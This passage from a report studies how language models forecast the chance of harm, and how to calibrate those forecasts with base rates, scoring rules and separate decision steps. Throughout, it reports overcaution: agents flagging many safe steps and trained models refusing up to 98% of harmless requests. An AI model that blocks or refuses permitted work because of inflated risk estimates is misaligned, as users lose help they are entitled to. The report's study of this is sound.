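The effect of inflated forecasts depends on the threshold. At 10%, which would be correct if forecasts were accurate, they stop the expert from doing a job worth 8 on average. At 70%, they change neither decision. At 50%, they improve the outcome by stopping the novice, whom accurate forecasts would have let climb.

False alarms also add up over a long task. In the simulated housework, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 57% of safe steps and GPT-5.1 flagged 29%. If every flag blocked the step and false alarms were independent, five safe steps would all get through less than 2% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 18% of the time with GPT-5.1. A blocked agent can try another approach, so not every false alarm ends the task, but each one takes time and may lead the agent to a worse plan.

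An advisory forecast does less damage because the agent doesn't have to follow it. Suppose that an agent would climb without advice, consults the forecast 40% of the time and follows it in 90% of those cases. It then acts on 36% of false alarms about the expert, which reduces the average loss from 8 to about 2.9. But it also fails to act on 64% of correct warnings about the novice, whose climb is worth −10. Making the forecast advisory reduces the harm from false alarms and the benefit from correct warnings by the same proportion.

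The formula also shows why a cautious decision doesn't prove that the forecast behind it was inflated. A check with a 50% threshold that inflates the odds of harm ninefold blocks an action once its real risk reaches 10%, and so does a check with a 10% threshold and accurate forecasts. Both would block the same climbs, so nobody could tell from their decisions alone which one overestimates danger.

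A refusal is weaker evidence still, because it may not involve a forecast at all. Suppose models with inflated forecasts refuse 60% of a set of harmless requests, and models with accurate forecasts refuse 50% of the same requests because of their wording. If the two kinds of model are equally likely at the start, one refusal raises the probability that a model has inflated forecasts from 50% to only about 55%.

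Researchers could learn much more by asking a model for a probability of harm and checking it against real outcomes. They should ask before the model commits to a decision, because models tend to rate an action as safer once they have taken it.

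## Prompts and context that make forecasts more accurate

Telling a model to worry less will probably lower its harm forecasts, but it may lower them for dangerous jobs as well as safe ones. Rewording the question has so far done little to bring forecasts closer to what actually happens. Data on other cases should help more, provided those cases are really comparable.

### Stating the base rate

Besides their sixty open-ended scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama gave the models fifteen items that stated a probability or made it easy to work out. In one, the models had to give the chance of drawing a heart from a pack of cards. Another was about a graduate programme that accepts 25% of applicants. All the models gave the correct figure.

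This shows that models can read a probability and repeat it. Forecasting also involves deciding which group a case belongs to and how far it differs from a typical member of that group. If the applicant had excellent grades, for example, 25% would be only a starting point. These items required neither decision, and the models were instructed to use any statistics in the scenario and add no outside assumptions.

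The result is evidence against the simplest version of the inflation view, that a model overstates any risk it reports. But the published examples concern dice, cards, coins, investors and admissions, so a model might still give too little weight to a stated accident rate.

Cho and Koshiyama also designed a graded version of the test. The scenario first gives no information about the acceptance rate, then a hint such as "most applicants are rejected", then an exact rate of 10%. The hints are closer to real forecasting because users rarely know an exact rate. The model has to turn "most" into a number, though it could mean 55% or 95%. However, the published results cover only the versions with no information and with the exact rate, so they don't show how much a vague hint helps.

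*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) suggests that giving models a base rate can improve their forecasts on average while making them less sensitive to the individual case. Models read evidence and estimated the chance that a scientific hypothesis would be supported. When a supported hypothesis was paired with an unsupported one, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 gave the supported one the higher probability in about three quarters of possible pairs, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than always answering 50%, the base rate. Telling models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at distinguishing supported hypotheses from unsupported ones.

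*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Showing a model an outside probability for each event improved its Brier score from 0.102 to 0.098, but it also moved the model's forecasts closer to the outside ones, reducing the average gap from 12.6 points to 7.2. Combining the two forecasts then brought 53% less benefit, because the model was partly repeating a number the researchers already had.

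Stating a base rate could also make a model's forecasts less sensitive to skill. A model told that 3% of climbs fail might answer 3% for both novices and experts.

### Warnings and other forecasting prompts

Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell by only 3.6 points, from 49.5% to about 46%. They compare this drop with the model's Skew of +10 and conclude that the warning removed about a third of the bias.

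That comparison doesn't work. If the model had followed the warning by lowering every forecast of success by 5 points and raising every forecast of failure by 5, the sums and the model's Skew would have stayed the same. A single average also can't show which answers changed or whether they became more accurate.

To write a warning like this, a researcher also has to know which way the model errs. Cho and Koshiyama didn't test a warning against pessimism. If one worked, it might lower the forecast of harm for a novice who is in danger as well as for an expert.

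In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 changes to a plain request for a probability against real outcomes. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) answered 100 questions on subjects such as conflict, weather and elections. All the questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

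The table shows some of the results. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end this way | −0.014 | 42.7% | 15.2 |
| Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | −0.011 | 42.8% | 15.9 |
| Imagine that the event happened, then that it didn't | −0.008 | 46.9% | 15.4 |
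| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | 45.8% | 13.7 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 47.6% | 19.9 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 | 47.0% | 17.5 |

None of the improvements was statistically significant in the main analysis. In a simpler analysis, three prompts did significantly better than the plain request: the two that refer to frequencies and one that has the model step back from the question first. The Bayesian and propose-evaluate-select prompts did significantly worse in both analyses.

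The Bayesian prompt also produced the boldest forecasts of the 38 prompts, on average almost 20 percentage points away from 50%. A user comparing it with the plain request might have preferred its more decisive answers, although they were less accurate.

The frequency prompts may help partly because they lower forecasts in general. The six prompts with the lowest average forecasts all improved accuracy slightly, while the five with the highest all made it worse. This fits Spiro's finding that models overestimate the chance of "yes". But lowering every forecast has limited benefit. In a second experiment, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the two frequency prompts. The average forecast dropped to 38.4%, but the Brier score improved by only 0.004.

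Other combinations did no better. One long prompt combined every technique from research on human forecasters that had seemed to help. It improved the score by 0.009, which was not significant. Another prompt, written by expert human forecasters, asks for odds under several conditions. It made the score worse by 0.023.

The models are old, and few of the questions concern personal injury. The frequency prompts also require the model to supply the historical rate itself, so they don't test what happens when a user provides a reliable accident record.

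### Learning from recorded outcomes

Training on outcomes has produced clearer gains than prompting. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) rewarded a model using proper scoring rules such as the Brier score, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true estimate. On 965 new questions, every trained version had a better Brier score and better calibration than the original model. The trained versions also gave low probabilities much more often. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, this kind of training improved both calibration and the ability to distinguish cases, whereas prompting had improved one at the expense of the other.

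Adjusting a model's forecasts afterwards takes fewer resources than changing the model. In *Change My View?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B predicted whether someone in an online discussion would be persuaded. Rescaling its forecasts with a small amount of outcome data improved the Brier score from 0.312 to 0.238, which was still slightly worse than the reference forecast. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a general model with a small calibration program added did better than models fine-tuned for forecasting. Human forecasters did much better than both.

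An adjustment based only on the model's forecast can correct general pessimism but not a failure to account for skill. If the model gives a novice climber and an expert climber the same 20% risk, any formula applied to that number will return the same answer for both. To distinguish them, the adjustment would also need the climber's skill level as an input.

### Separating the forecast from the decision

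A model that weighs the risk and the stakes in a single answer may let one distort the other. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether separating these tasks helps. Models could answer a multiple-choice question or decline. In the strictest setting, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 8 and declining scored 0, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 8/9, or about 89%.

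The researchers compared several ways of asking:

- One prompt explained the scoring and let the model answer or decline.
- One prompt explained the scoring and told the model to answer, state its confidence and then decide.
- Three separate requests covered the answer, the confidence and the decision, and only the request for a decision mentioned the scoring.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, six models averaged −3.47 points per question with the basic prompt, −3.43 with the steps in one prompt, and −1.31 with the steps in separate requests. Even with separate requests, they would have scored higher by declining every question. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also scored better with separate requests but stayed below zero.

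Separate requests can also lead to needless caution. In a low-risk setting, a correct answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1. Even a random guess among four options then gains 1.25 points on average, so the models should always have answered. With separate requests they still declined some questions, and GPT-4o-mini's score on GPQA fell to 0.14, compared with 0.32 when it had no option to decline. (A score of 1 means that every answer was right.)

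The main problem seems to be how the models decide whether to answer. For a later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, the researchers read 100 answers given with the basic prompt and found that the models had calculated expected values in only 4. In simple gambles with no exam question attached, they did so in 95 out of 100. A more accurate forecast would not have prevented the mistake in one reply, where the model put its confidence at 95% but argued against answering because the potential loss was so large. Answering had an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = +0.55 points.

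The way researchers ask a model for its confidence also affects calibration. When Wu, Tam and colleagues showed a model only the letter of its chosen answer, its confidence was better calibrated than when they also showed the model its reasoning. The final scores were higher in 10 of 12 comparisons.

All of this concerns a model's confidence in its own exam answers, and the models date from early 2025 or before. But the same method would be easy to apply to a climb. One request would ask for the probability of failure without mentioning the stakes, and a second would give the model that probability, along with B and L, and ask for a decision.

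### Listing failures and projecting consequences

Another approach is to make the model think about what could go wrong before it answers. *InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had models list possible harms, analyse their consequences, set limits to prevent them and only then reply. It tested this as a prompt and as a form of training. On TRIDENT, a set of harmful requests about law, medicine and finance, other models rated the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The prompt alone lowered the average for Qwen-3-8B from 3.12 to 2.02, and the full training lowered it to 1.22.

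Since every request in TRIDENT is harmful, a model that refused everything would do well on it. The researchers did test the trained models for false alarms, with the harmless but alarming questions in XSTest:

| Model and training | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuning only | 98.0% |
| Qwen-3-8B, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 36.1% |
| Qwen-3-8B, the same with a penalty for needless refusals | 32.0% |

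The paper reports no false-alarm rate for the prompt alone, the version most users could try. The trained models' false-alarm rates are high enough to suggest that some of the safety gain comes from refusing more requests of every kind. Training on consequence reasoning also increased over-refusal, doubling or tripling it on CB-Bench.

As a control, Kim, Kim and colleagues also rewrote the training examples so that the model listed positive goals instead of harms, keeping the length and structure the same. The resulting model was just as safe and also refused 98% of the harmless requests. So, at least in fine-tuning, the effect did not come from thinking about failure.

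*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that projects a branching series of events that might follow from a piece of advice. The system labels each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, identifies which groups of people would be affected, and revises the advice accordingly. When the system was used with a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model, GPT-4o chose the revised replies over ordinary step-by-step replies in 95% of cases on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful instructions. The system also improved classification of 100 prompts chosen to test for indirect harm by over 20%.

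The study reports no separate false-alarm rate, so it can't show how often the system would predict trouble from good advice. In one case study, a user asks for software that detects emissions tests, as in the Volkswagen scandal. The system predicts investigations and public anger and advises against the plan. But the researchers chose this case because it had ended badly, so a system that predicted a scandal for every plan would also have passed.

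Neither method produces a probability that anyone can check. Sun, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the uncertainty in each series of events, and 71.6% of the errors they found in the projections were mistakes about cause and effect. A projected disaster can also seem more likely than it is because each step looks likely. If it depends on five events in a row, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, its probability is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

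A list of failures can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a model lists seven independent ways a climb could fail and gives each a 3% chance. Together they imply a 19% chance of at least one failure. If records show that only 3% of climbs fail for any reason, the individual estimates must be far too high. The list may still reveal a danger the user had missed, but the combined probability needs checking against the records.

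The best evidence on whether this kind of thinking improves forecasts comes from the prompt with instructions to imagine an event both happening and not happening. It improved the Brier score by 0.008, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A procedure for asking about harm

The procedure below combines the methods that have some support. No study found so far has tested all the steps together.

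1. Define the harm and the time span. "Will the job go wrong?" could refer to a broken flowerpot or a death. "Will anyone need medical treatment for an injury before the crew leaves?" has an answer that someone can record. The definition should say whether minor harms count, because a model that considers only the worst outcome may overlook them.
2. Give the reference class, meaning the group of comparable cases, with the number of cases and the number of failures. Include details that might make this case different, such as the weather or the state of the tree. It is better to state the count than to rely on the model remembering failures from earlier in the conversation, since Barkan and colleagues found that some models barely adjusted to those.
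3. State the actor's skill and the evidence for it. "The employer has checked her certificate and her record of 400 climbs" tells the model much more than "I'm an expert". Say whether the reference class already consists of people with that level of skill.
4. Ask for the probability of success and the probability of failure in separate conversations, then rescale them to add up to 100%. Do this once with the context from steps 2 and 3 and once without it, so that the effect of the context is visible.
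5. Only then ask what to do. Supply the rescaled probability, the gain B and the loss L, along with any rules that apply, and have the model calculate the expected value.
6. Record what happens and score the forecasts, including those for jobs that the model advised against but someone did anyway.

The rescaling method in step 4 matters for rare harms. If a model estimates success at 99% and failure at 10%, dividing by the total puts failure at about 9%, while averaging the direct estimate of 10% with the 1% implied by the success estimate gives 5.5%. Researchers should therefore choose a method before they see the outcomes.

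The scores in step 6 are hard to interpret without a baseline. Li and colleagues recommend comparing a model with a forecaster who gives every case the base rate, because a low Brier score may only mean that the events were easy to predict. When 3% of jobs fail, that forecaster has an expected score of 0.0291. A forecaster who always gives a 0% chance of failure scores 0.0300, which is almost as good. The signed error separates the two more clearly, since it is zero for the first and −3 percentage points for the second.

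### An example with 200 jobs

Suppose a tree-care company asks a model for the chance that a pruning job will fail, meaning any injury or property damage that day. The numbers here are made up. Without context, the model estimates an 81% chance of success and a 27% chance of failure. These add up to 108%, so rescaling them to total 100% makes the chance of failure 27/108, or 25%.

The company's records list 200 comparable jobs, of which six failed, so the base rate is 3%. If 3% is the true rate, the expected Brier score of the unaided forecast is

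(0.25 − 0.03)² + 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0484 + 0.0291 = 0.0775.

A forecast of 3% makes the first term zero and scores 0.0291. This improvement of 0.0484 is more than three times the largest gain from any prompt Schoenegger and colleagues tested, but only because the example assumes a badly inflated forecast and a perfect record.

A real record would give a less certain estimate, because six failures in 200 jobs are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 6%. That is still precise enough to reject a forecast of 25%. If the company accepts jobs with a failure rate below 10%, it should go ahead, but if its threshold is 4%, it would need more data.

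Now suppose experts fail half as often as the average for these jobs, so the forecast for an expert is 1.5%. If experts did 80 of the 200 jobs, the other climbers must fail about 4% of the time to produce the 3% average, so a model that lowers its forecast for experts should raise its forecast for the others. The evidence that experts fail half as often has to come from a larger dataset than the company's own records, because 80 expert jobs would produce only about one failure.

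If experts did all 200 jobs, the 3% already reflects their skill, so halving it would count that skill twice and make the forecast too low.

The table compares these forecasts with two based on bad information, using the same gain of 10 and loss of 90 as the earlier climbing example.

| Situation | Forecast | True rate | Signed error | Expected Brier score | Decision at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
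| Ordinary job, no context | 25% | 3% | +22 points | 0.0775 | Don't climb (wrong) |
| Ordinary job, correct record | 3% | 3% | 0 | 0.0291 | Climb (right) |
| Expert, correct record and skill | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0 | 0.0148 | Climb (right) |
| Dead tree, record of healthy trees | 3% | 20% | −17 | 0.1889 | Climb (wrong) |
| Beginner who claims to be an expert | 1.5% | 12% | −10.5 | 0.1166 | Climb (wrong) |

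For the dead tree, the company used a record of the wrong kind of job. The model's unaided forecast of 25% would have had a better expected Brier score, 0.1625, and led to the right decision. A precise figure from the wrong reference class can lead to a worse forecast than a vague guess, especially if the model repeats it as readily as the models in OptimismBench repeated an acceptance rate. Asking the model how this job differs from those in the record might reveal the mistake.

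The beginner's real risk is higher than the 4% for the company's less expert climbers, because the company doesn't send beginners up trees and its records contain none. If the model can't check a claim of expertise, its forecast should again allow for false ones. With 80% of such claims true and the rest made by beginners, the calibrated forecast is

0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 12% = 3.6%.

This is higher than the 3% for an average job in the company's records. An unverified claim of expertise should raise the forecast slightly in this case, while a certificate the employer has checked should halve it.
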